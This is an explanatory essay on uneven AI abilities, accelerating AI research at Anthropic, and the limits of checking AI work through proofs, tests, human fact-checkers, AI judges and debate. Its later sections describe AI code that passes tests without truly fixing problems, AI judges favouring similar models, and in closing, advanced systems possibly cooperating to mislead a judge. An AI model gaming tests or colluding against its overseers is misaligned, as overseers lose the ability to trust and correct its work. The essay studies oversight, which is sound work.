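Forecasts depend more on whether the gap is growing than on its current size. If it stays at 33-fold, or about five doublings, real work would follow the same path as benchmarks around 18 months later at METR's latest pace. If it keeps widening, forecasts based on benchmarks become less accurate every month. Naam argues that it is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

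Four months is a short period, though, and the tasks changed during the year. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers gave agents more complex and longer-running work as 2026 went on. If people respond to better agents by giving them vaguer or harder requests of the same length, the measured horizon can stay flat while the agents improve. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks leave out the messiness of real requests.

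### How slow tasks limit the whole

If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits how fast the whole job can go. For example, a researcher might spend 32 hours of a 40-hour project on coding, running experiments and writing up, and the other 8 deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, it takes 3.2 hours and the whole project takes 11.2, which is about 3.6 times faster than before. Deciding then takes up 71% of the researcher's time, up from 20%.

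Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share becomes 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Once AI is fast at most of the work, improving the weakest part brings the largest gains. If the researcher made decisions twice as fast, the project would take 7.2 hours, compared with 8 hours if the coding, experiments and writing took no time at all. So if AI's abilities are very uneven, impressive results in its strong areas may do little to speed up research.

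The formula assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of every kind of work, but researchers can often replace judgment with effort. Someone who can't tell which of five experiments will work may run all five if agents make that easy. If 10,000 agents work on a proof, a few good ideas among thousands of bad ones may be enough, because a proof checker can identify a correct proof. This approach fails when experiments need scarce computing power or when nobody can tell which result is best.

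Another complication is that people do more of a task when it takes less effort. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, and points out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. In one common economic model, the growth factor for a researcher's output equals the growth factor for code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is 40%, eight times as much code gives 8^0.4, or about 2.3 times the output.

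This estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If agents use twice as many lines for the same job, the true increase in code is fourfold, and the same model gives a gain of only 1.7 times. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

### Doubled progress at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the effect on AI progress itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

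Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change in pace. That explanation is much harder to defend when unreleased internal models are included.

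When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's figures are the better guide.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

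The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company has said only that it "may imminently" do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review.

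Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This conclusion is especially hard to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and faster progress on those tasks does not show that models' judgment is improving twice as fast.

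A doubling is also too small to rule out bottlenecks. If AI causes 80% of a doubling, it makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, this could happen if AI made half of the research ten times faster and left the other half unchanged. This is only a rough guide because progress also depends on computing power, and each further advance may take more research than the last.

In this example, making the same half of the work a hundred times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to just under 2. Any large further gain would require AI to speed up the other half. If a fifth of the work always stayed at human speed, progress could still reach five times its pre-AI speed, so human judgment could set a limit that doesn't show up in the next year's figures.

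## Why AI ability is uneven

AI does better at work that a program can score than at work that needs judgment, and researchers offer several explanations. Models may lack training data on some subjects, or developers may be unable to reward good work automatically. Developers also choose which skills to pay for, and machines perceive and remember differently from people. These explanations overlap, because a developer who wants a skill usually buys data and builds rewards for it, but they lead to different predictions about larger models.

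### Missing training data

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a large collection of text. It gets more practice at whatever appears often, so it may do badly on something rare even if people find it easy. This explanation is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia scrambled a million boards at random, solved each one with an ordinary algorithm, and wrote each solution as a string of symbols, 16 for the starting board and one for each move. He then trained a GPT (the type of model behind ChatGPT) to predict the next symbol.

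The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

This happens because random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably had no starting board that simple. Every training solution passes through a board one move from the end, but only after a long record of earlier moves. A person would see the same position whether they started there or reached it after many moves, but the model had never had to start there.

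More data of the same kind would barely help, because only two of the puzzle's 10.5 trillion boards are one move from the solution, and even a billion random boards would almost certainly include neither. Adding a small set of deliberately chosen easy boards would probably fix the problem. If large models have similar gaps, they may remain poor at rare tasks for a long time, even as they grow, until someone collects the right examples.

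### Gaps between known points

Bhatia's model has one large gap in its training. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans studies a system with many gaps of different sizes.

A simple model places every possible question on a line, with similar questions close together. The AI system has the right answers at scattered points. It estimates the answer to any question between two of these points by drawing a straight line between their answers. The true answers follow a random walk along the line, so the estimate is least reliable in the middle of a gap. At a distance d into a gap of length X, the expected squared error is d(X − d)/X. This averages X/6 over the whole gap, so doubling the gap's length doubles its average squared error.

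Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone at a random place on the bridge has an 80% chance of being on an 8-metre span, so the span they are on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

If the points are scattered at random, the difference is a factor of two. Let λ be the average number of known points per unit of line, so that the average gap is 1/λ. Gap lengths x then follow the density λe^(−λx), and a random question falls in a gap of length x with a chance proportional to x. The average length of the gap around a question is therefore:

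average of x² / average of x = (2/λ²) / (1/λ) = 2/λ

A quicker derivation gives the same result. With randomly scattered points, the average distance from any question to the next known point is 1/λ in each direction, so the gap around the question has an average length of 2/λ. The average squared error users meet is one-sixth of that, or 1/(3λ), which is twice the 1/(6λ) that averaging over gaps would suggest.

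| Known points per unit | Average gap | Average gap around a random question | Average squared error | Questions in gaps over twice the average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.033 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0033 | 41% |

As an AI's knowledge becomes denser, its average error falls in proportion, but its relative unevenness doesn't change. The gaps in its knowledge all shrink together, so the standard deviation of their lengths always equals the average length. Gans suggests that this is why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

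That conclusion depends on the standard people use. Suppose someone is satisfied with answers from any gap up to 2 units long. With one known point per unit, 41% of questions fall in longer gaps. With ten points per unit, about one in 23 million does. The errors are still as uneven relative to their average, but this person would hardly ever notice an error.

The result also assumes that new knowledge arrives at random. If engineers put a pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span, the spans become 2, 4 and 4 metres. The span under a walker is then, on average, only 8% longer than the mean span, compared with 36% before. Developers who look for their model's failures and collect data to fix them do something similar, so larger models could become more even than Gans's baseline predicts. The factor of two also affects only evaluations that count every gap once. A benchmark made from a random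 sample of users' questions would measure the right average.

### Errors that more data doesn't fix

Some failures have other causes. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) describes small networks trained on a game with two layers of rules. In each round, four weights go into five slots, and the lower layer adds up the weight in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1, which is low at 12 or less, high at 24 or more, and neutral in between. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a neutral total leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next total is low half the time and high a quarter of the time. When it is on, those chances are reversed.

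The networks learned to predict the chances for the next round from the weights they were shown, though nobody taught them to add. Their average error was less than a thirtieth of the maximum the study allowed for a pass. But on sequences that Tsiokos built to test them, the worst predictions put about a quarter of the probability on the wrong outcomes, which is the size of error a network would make if it had the switch in the wrong position.

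Tsiokos then checked three similar networks on all 24,435 possible boards. Together they misclassified 473 boards, and 433 of those had totals within one unit of a cutoff, although only 4% of all boards do. This is a small example of local unevenness, because totals of 12 and 13 look almost the same but need different treatment.

Extra practice on boards at the cutoffs didn't reliably fix the errors. How the information reached the prediction mattered more, and a network could have the right information without using it well. When Tsiokos supplied exact totals using a separate input for each possible value, the networks misread at most 2 boards. When he supplied the same totals as ordinary numbers, they misread between 10 and 317. Other networks had learned to output the totals, and feeding those outputs into the prediction cut misreads by a factor of 1.3 to 17.

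Further training can also damage a skill. Tsiokos started with a component that added correctly in all 1,555 test cases and trained it only on predicting the next round. After one update with a standard training method, it added correctly in 5 to 518 of the cases, depending on the run.

These two small systems show that ordinary training is enough to produce uneven ability. The researchers controlled the data and knew every right answer, so they could trace many of the failures to a cause, which is rarely possible with a large model. But the results don't show how much each cause matters in a system like Claude or GPT-6. Large models learn from much broader data, and many can write a program to solve a sliding puzzle. Tsiokos used only three training runs per condition, could not explain some of the failures, and says that larger systems still need testing.

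### Rewards that a program can give

After a model has learned from text, developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in successful attempts. A program can score code by running it, but it can't easily score a marketing plan.

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when people agree on what a good answer is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely matches quality, and answers can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. Devising a diet that works fails most of these conditions, since anyone can propose a diet quickly but finding out whether it works takes years.

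The recent acceleration in mathematics and programming fits this claim well. Jason Wei also points out that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. This is weaker evidence, because tasks that are hard to verify seldom become popular benchmarks.

If the claim is right, larger models will stay uneven as long as some work is hard to check. But people can make work easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in October 2026 that AI companies had paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed standards for good work in fields without objective tests, such as financial analysis and advertising. On one Mercor project, hundreds of people wrote sample requests, ideal answers and lists of criteria, spending hours on each. Written criteria are still less reliable for judging quality than tests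 that run code.

### What developers pay for

Karpathy thinks that checkability only partly explains why AI ability is uneven. In Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), an interview, he says it also depends on which tasks "labs care" about. His example is chess, at which GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy believes this was because someone at OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data, though many people took it as a sign of general progress. He is recalling something he read online, so the example illustrates his idea but is weak evidence for it.

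Programming is valuable, and its results can be checked. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy says that AI companies put the largest share of their teams on skills like this because business customers pay for them. A newsletter from Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on practice environments for reinforcement learning.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* roughly shows where developers and researchers direct their attention. The benchmarks it counts cover 29 of 36 computer and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells AI tests and training data, so it has an interest in showing gaps. The map also shows what people test, which may differ from what they train models to do.

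To separate the effects of checkability and investment, researchers would need tasks that are easy to check but that developers have little reason to work on. The games in ARC-AGI-3 were close to such tasks before their launch, and OpenAI's scores on them rose steeply after the company studied its models' failures. Claude's relative strength in agent work also fits Anthropic's priorities. So investment probably matters as well as checkability, and a neglected skill could improve quickly once a company decides to work on it.

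*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. Training has a limited budget, so effort spent on one skill leaves less for the others unless the skills overlap. Shu and Wei predict that a larger model trained towards the same narrow goal will improve broadly but remain uneven. They don't test this with experiments, and the result depends heavily on how much skills overlap.

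### Whether checkable training improves other work

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that were good at mathematics and found that for most of them, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. The training method made a big difference. When they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B only on mathematics, its score on a coding test rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, and its average on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. Versions trained to copy worked solutions fell below 30% on those tasks.

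Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. This complicates the earlier result, which seemed to show that reinforcement learning on mathematics improves almost everything.

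Cheng and colleagues think this happens because reinforcement learning changes which strategies a model tends to use. Across 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. Performance on another task improves if the strategies the model now tends to use suit that task, and falls if they crowd out one the task needs. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that never appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Training may have introduced these strategies, or they may have been too rare to show up in 16 attempts.

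Open-ended work seems to benefit less. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics, and a program checked its answers. Another was trained on conversation, and a reward model, an AI trained to predict what people prefer, scored its replies.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
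|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training one copy of a model on mathematics improved its coding a great deal and its conversation somewhat, but a copy trained on conversation did about twice as well at conversation. A similar model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, from many subjects, still scored only 30.3% on conversation, so more checkable data didn't close the gap.

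Transfer in the other direction was much stronger. The copy that practised conversation gained almost as much in mathematics as the one that practised mathematics, although nothing checked its answers against a key. So automatic checking may be less essential than Jason Wei's claim implies, at least for early gains in small models. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may recognize some correct reasoning. An AI judged the conversations, and it may favour some of the same features as the reward model, but the gap remained on a second test that discounts length and formatting.

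Judging by the best evidence, then, training on tasks with checkable answers also improves performance on other tasks, but unevenly. It helps most with other tasks that have right answers, and its effect on the rest depends on the model. All three studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose developers train on a much wider mix of tasks. That wider mix could strengthen transfer between tasks or make it less necessary.

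### Memory and perception

AI's abilities might be uneven compared with people's even if its training were perfectly balanced, because the two start from different strengths. Karpathy argues in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) that human brains developed for survival in a tribe, while language models developed by imitating text and earning rewards on tasks such as mathematics puzzles. Moravec made a similar point about computers in 1998.

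Some of this unevenness comes from how models receive information. Language models receive text as tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, rather than as individual letters. This is probably one reason models famously miscounted the letters in "strawberry", a failure Karpathy thinks developers have since patched.

Memory is a more serious difference. A person learns from each day's work, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it has to keep track of a task through the text in its context window. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models including GPT-5 lost track of the board in the 8-puzzle, a smaller version of Bhatia's game, when they couldn't write code to help.

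Making models bigger doesn't necessarily fix weaknesses in memory. GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 at storing long-term memories. But better software around the model can help a lot, as OpenAI's adapted setup did on ARC-AGI-3. These weaknesses could therefore last through several generations of models and then shrink suddenly when developers change the design.

The same differences also give AI some of its largest advantages. A model can draw on far more text than anyone could read, and a company can run thousands of copies at once, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem. AI would keep these advantages even if every gap in its training data were filled, so it could match people at their best skills and still be far ahead on others.

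## Whether people can check AI where it is strongest

People have the most to gain from AI at tasks where it is far ahead of them, but its mistakes may also be hardest for them to spot there. This matters for *oversight*, in which people, or tools acting for them, judge AI work and correct or stop it when it is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible "dependency trap", in which people want AI's help in fields where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but need that judgment to know whether the help is any good.

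The argument is that people are least able to check AI's work where AI is furthest ahead of them, because checking work takes skill in the field.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Checking takes skill, but often much less than doing the work. Solving a sudoku can take an hour, while checking a finished one takes a minute and requires only spotting repeated numbers. But skill in the field isn't always enough, since the consultants whom GPT-4 misled were doing a familiar kind of work.

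The claim about AI's lead is true almost by definition, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. Suppose that, on a common scale, people score 80 in mathematics and AI scores 95, while people score 30 in an obscure language and AI scores 40. AI's lead is larger in mathematics, but people are probably better at checking mathematics because they know the subject better. A large lead can come from AI being very good as well as from people being bad. A large lead still makes checking more likely to fail, because a system far ahead of its checkers can produce work too difficult for them to follow.

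The main reply to the argument is that AI tends to be strongest where its work is easy to check, because developers can train it most effectively there. But AI can also become good at work that is hard to check, as the small model did when Yin and colleagues trained it on conversation.

How good AI is at a task and how easy the task is to check are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations exist.

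| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is strong** | Proving a theorem that someone has stated precisely | Answering a medical question for someone with no medical training |
| **AI is weak** | Building a 3D model that matches a client's drawing | Choosing a research project that will pay off in ten years |

When AI does poor work that is easy to check, the errors waste time but fool few people. Where AI is weak and checking is hard, many errors may get through, but people lose little by doing the work themselves. The argument applies best where AI is strong and checking is hard, because its errors are rare, convincing and slow to find.

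A better AI system can leave more undetected errors than a worse one if its work is harder to check. Suppose one system gets 10% of its outputs wrong, and checkers miss 5% of those errors. Out of 100 outputs, an average of 0.5 errors go undetected. If a second system gets only 3% of its outputs wrong but checkers miss 70% of those errors, an average of 2.1 go undetected, about four times as many.

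The second system would get down to 0.5 only if checkers missed no more than 17% of its errors or its error rate fell to about 0.7%. These numbers are invented, and the second system would still be safer if nobody checked either system's work. But the example shows why an overseer cannot predict from an AI's accuracy alone how many mistakes will reach the people who use its work.

### Proofs that a computer checks

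AI is easiest to oversee in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small core program accepts only steps that follow from the rules of logic. The check is the same whether a student or 10,000 AI agents wrote the proof, and it works even if no person could have found it. So even if AI gets far better than people at finding proofs, checking a finished one will take no more mathematical skill than it does now.

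But Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to check that this statement matches what mathematicians meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone forgets this and asks an AI system whether (a − b) + b always equals a, the system could return a valid disproof, because when a is 3 and b is 5, the left side equals 5. Lean would accept the disproof, although the claim is true in ordinary arithmetic.

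Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice. If two of a theorem's assumptions can never both be true, any conclusion follows logically from them, so Lean will accept a proof that is valid but from which mathematicians learn nothing.

Writing a correct formal statement can itself take expertise. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal language (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*). A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language. The problems no longer needed translation, but people had to judge the proofs.

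Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading a proof. If a theorem and its definitions take up two pages and the proof takes up 500, a mathematician who trusts Lean has to read only the two pages. There is more to check when a theorem depends on many new definitions, because a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is important or who deserves credit for it, which is what the dispute over Navier–Stokes is about.

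Few other kinds of work have anything like this. Nobody can write a formal statement that a good staff training plan must satisfy.

### Code that passes its tests

A computer can also check software by running tests on it, but tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. METR (2026) measured how much they miss on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told which changes came from AI. They judged that about half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge into the project.

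That estimate already allows for inconsistent reviewing. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%.

Some of the rejected AI changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem, even though the tests passed. An overseer who relied on the tests would have missed all of these faults, but broken code and unfixed problems are more serious because the software doesn't work properly.

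The comparison puts AI at a disadvantage because human developers usually get comments and can revise their work. It also helps AI, since METR asked the maintainers to ignore whether a change included proper tests of its own. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The changes were small. The human versions averaged about 17 lines, compared with over 500 in an earlier comparison that covered only 18 tasks and used METR's own staff as reviewers.

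If developers train models to pass tests, test scores might improve faster than the qualities that tests leave out. METR found some evidence of this, as the rate of acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. But the difference is only weakly significant. When METR includes only models that were the best available at release, it shrinks to about 4 points, with a very large margin of error.

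Good work can also fail tests. OpenAI points out that the tests in these projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's study. When the maintainers reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, they found a valid solution to only one of the problems.

### Turning maintainers' judgment into rules

Experts can make part of their judgment checkable by writing it down in advance. For example, *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition. More than 20 open-source maintainers built tasks for it from their own projects and listed what they would require before merging a solution. Programs check some of the requirements and a language model checks others, such as readability. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores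 zero.

Cognition checks the tests that the AI writes for its own code by running them on the original, faulty version of the program. They should fail there, because a test that passes on broken code can't show that the code has been fixed.

One task shows how ordinary tests can miss a mistake. A program printed warnings in many places, and Claude Opus 4.8 had to send them all through one new function. For warnings several lines long, it used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The user would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of these longer warnings would be saved. The maintainer's requirements ruled this out, so the solution failed.

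Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more essential requirements. Some of them test whether a model fixes every instance of a bug when the instructions mention only one.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
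| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Acceptable solutions can lose points for minor faults, so the scores don't measure the share of solutions a maintainer would merge. The share that meets every essential requirement is at least as high as the score and probably higher.

Opus 5.5 scored about a quarter higher than Kimi K3 on the earlier version and more than two and a half times as high on the new one. Larger tasks may explain part of the wider gap, but a less demanding check can also make models look more alike than they are. An overseer choosing between two models by tests alone could easily underestimate how much more correction one model's code needs than the other's.

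Maintainers can misjudge code too. When Cognition audited the reference solutions for its tasks, it often found subtle faults, even though many of the solutions came from changes that maintainers had already merged. In one audit, an AI agent discovered a security hole in a project's existing code. So AI can find errors that experts have missed in their own field.

The evidence from software therefore supports a weaker version of the argument. Experienced maintainers can recognize many of the problems in AI code, but quick checks miss them and thorough checks take time. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours building each FrontierCode task, which is practical for a benchmark but not for every change to a program. Anthropic merges eight times as much code as before. If a company does that without adding review hours, its reviewers spend an eighth as much time on each line.

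### Experiments with people as checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people check facts when the AI is better at it than they are, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker and people recruited online, who had no special training, searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts to measure its confidence. They then tried giving people only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

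| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

People improved the result even though they were less accurate than the AI overall. On the 280 sentences where the AI was uncertain, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3%. The AI's ability varied within a single task, and its confidence was a rough guide to where it was weaker.

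Even under the best arrangement, roughly three-quarters of the remaining errors were ones the AI was confident about, in the part of the work where it was strongest and nobody was checking. Based on the published figures, the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person judged. With help from the AI's quotations, people were wrong on only about 43 of the others.

The kind of help also mattered. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences it had judged correctly and worse on those it had got wrong. When they saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on the others, probably because the quotations gave them something to judge for themselves.

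The benefit disappeared in a later round, when people from the same group, now more practiced, scored 82.7% without help. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. Because the experiment relied on careful human raters for the correct answers, it can't show what happens when an error is too subtle for any person to find.

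Recchia and colleagues chose questions that were harder for their participants, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions before and after talking to a language model. The model answered three of the four correctly. People's accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all of the model's answers.

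For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes per question. Before researching each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time. Someone who accepted every answer would have got 36 questions right, and the freelancers averaged about 35. Half of them also had a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4, which did not help. After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

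A 2024 review of 106 experiments, as described by Margondai and colleagues, found a similar pattern, though most of the experiments used simpler AI than today's. A person and an AI working together usually beat either alone when the person was better at the task, but when the AI was better, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone.

Having a person check the AI's answers may be worthwhile even when it lowers the share of correct decisions, for example when a missed error could injure someone and a wrongly rejected answer wastes ten minutes. In such cases, how many of the AI's errors people catch matters more than average accuracy.

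*EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that judges teaching videos, reports that experts caught 44% of the errors planted in the system's verdicts and objected to 10% of its correct verdicts. The experts also seemed to notice many errors without changing their own ratings.

A 10% false alarm rate causes many more problems when errors are rare than when they are common. If 3 of every 100 verdicts are wrong, experts like these would catch 1.3 of them and object to 9.7 correct ones. Only about one objection in eight would be justified, and the people receiving the objections might start to ignore them.

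Checkers could also do worse in ordinary work than in these experiments. About a quarter of the ratings in *EduPanel* concerned planted errors, and a quarter of the answers that Recchia and colleagues used were wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention when they watch a system that rarely fails.

### AI systems as checkers

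If people miss too many errors, a second AI system could check everything the first one produces, but this helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines how often models share mistakes.

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the comparison has to allow for chance. The measure that Goel and colleagues build on is:

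similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 94%, they are 12 points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67.

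In that case, both models are wrong on 7% of questions. Each is wrong on 10%, so if the second model checks the first and misses the mistakes it would make itself, it misses 7 of every 10 errors, compared with 1 in 10 if their mistakes were unrelated. The refined version that Goel and colleagues use also separates cases where two models give the same wrong answer from cases where they give different ones, because a checker with a different wrong answer would at least disagree.

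They then had nine models judge other models' written answers to thousands of hard questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

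Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 openly available models with other companies' models of about the same accuracy, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is the most worrying result for oversight because, if this trend continues, a second model will become less useful as an independent check just as people come to depend on it more.

The evidence on similarity covers only multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or before. Shared mistakes matter less when checking is a different task from answering. A model that can't find a proof might still identify a false step in one, and a model that can run code can test the code instead of only predicting whether it works.

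Debate is meant to make checking easier for a weaker judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, ideally exposing each other's errors, and the judge decides who is right. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using AI models of different abilities as judges and debaters. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win about one game in 11.

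One estimate is that debate succeeds at most 51.7% of the time when the overseer is 400 points weaker than the system it oversees. A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so debate adds almost nothing at that gap.

More encouragingly, their results suggest that debate fails mainly because the judge is weak, and that stronger debaters may not make the problem much worse. On three of four sets of questions, judges with more general ability did better, while stronger debaters were no more successful than weaker ones. On the fourth set, the ability of judges and debaters had little effect. However, the judges were AI systems and the questions had known answers. Two advanced systems might also cooperate to mislead a judge instead of exposing each other.

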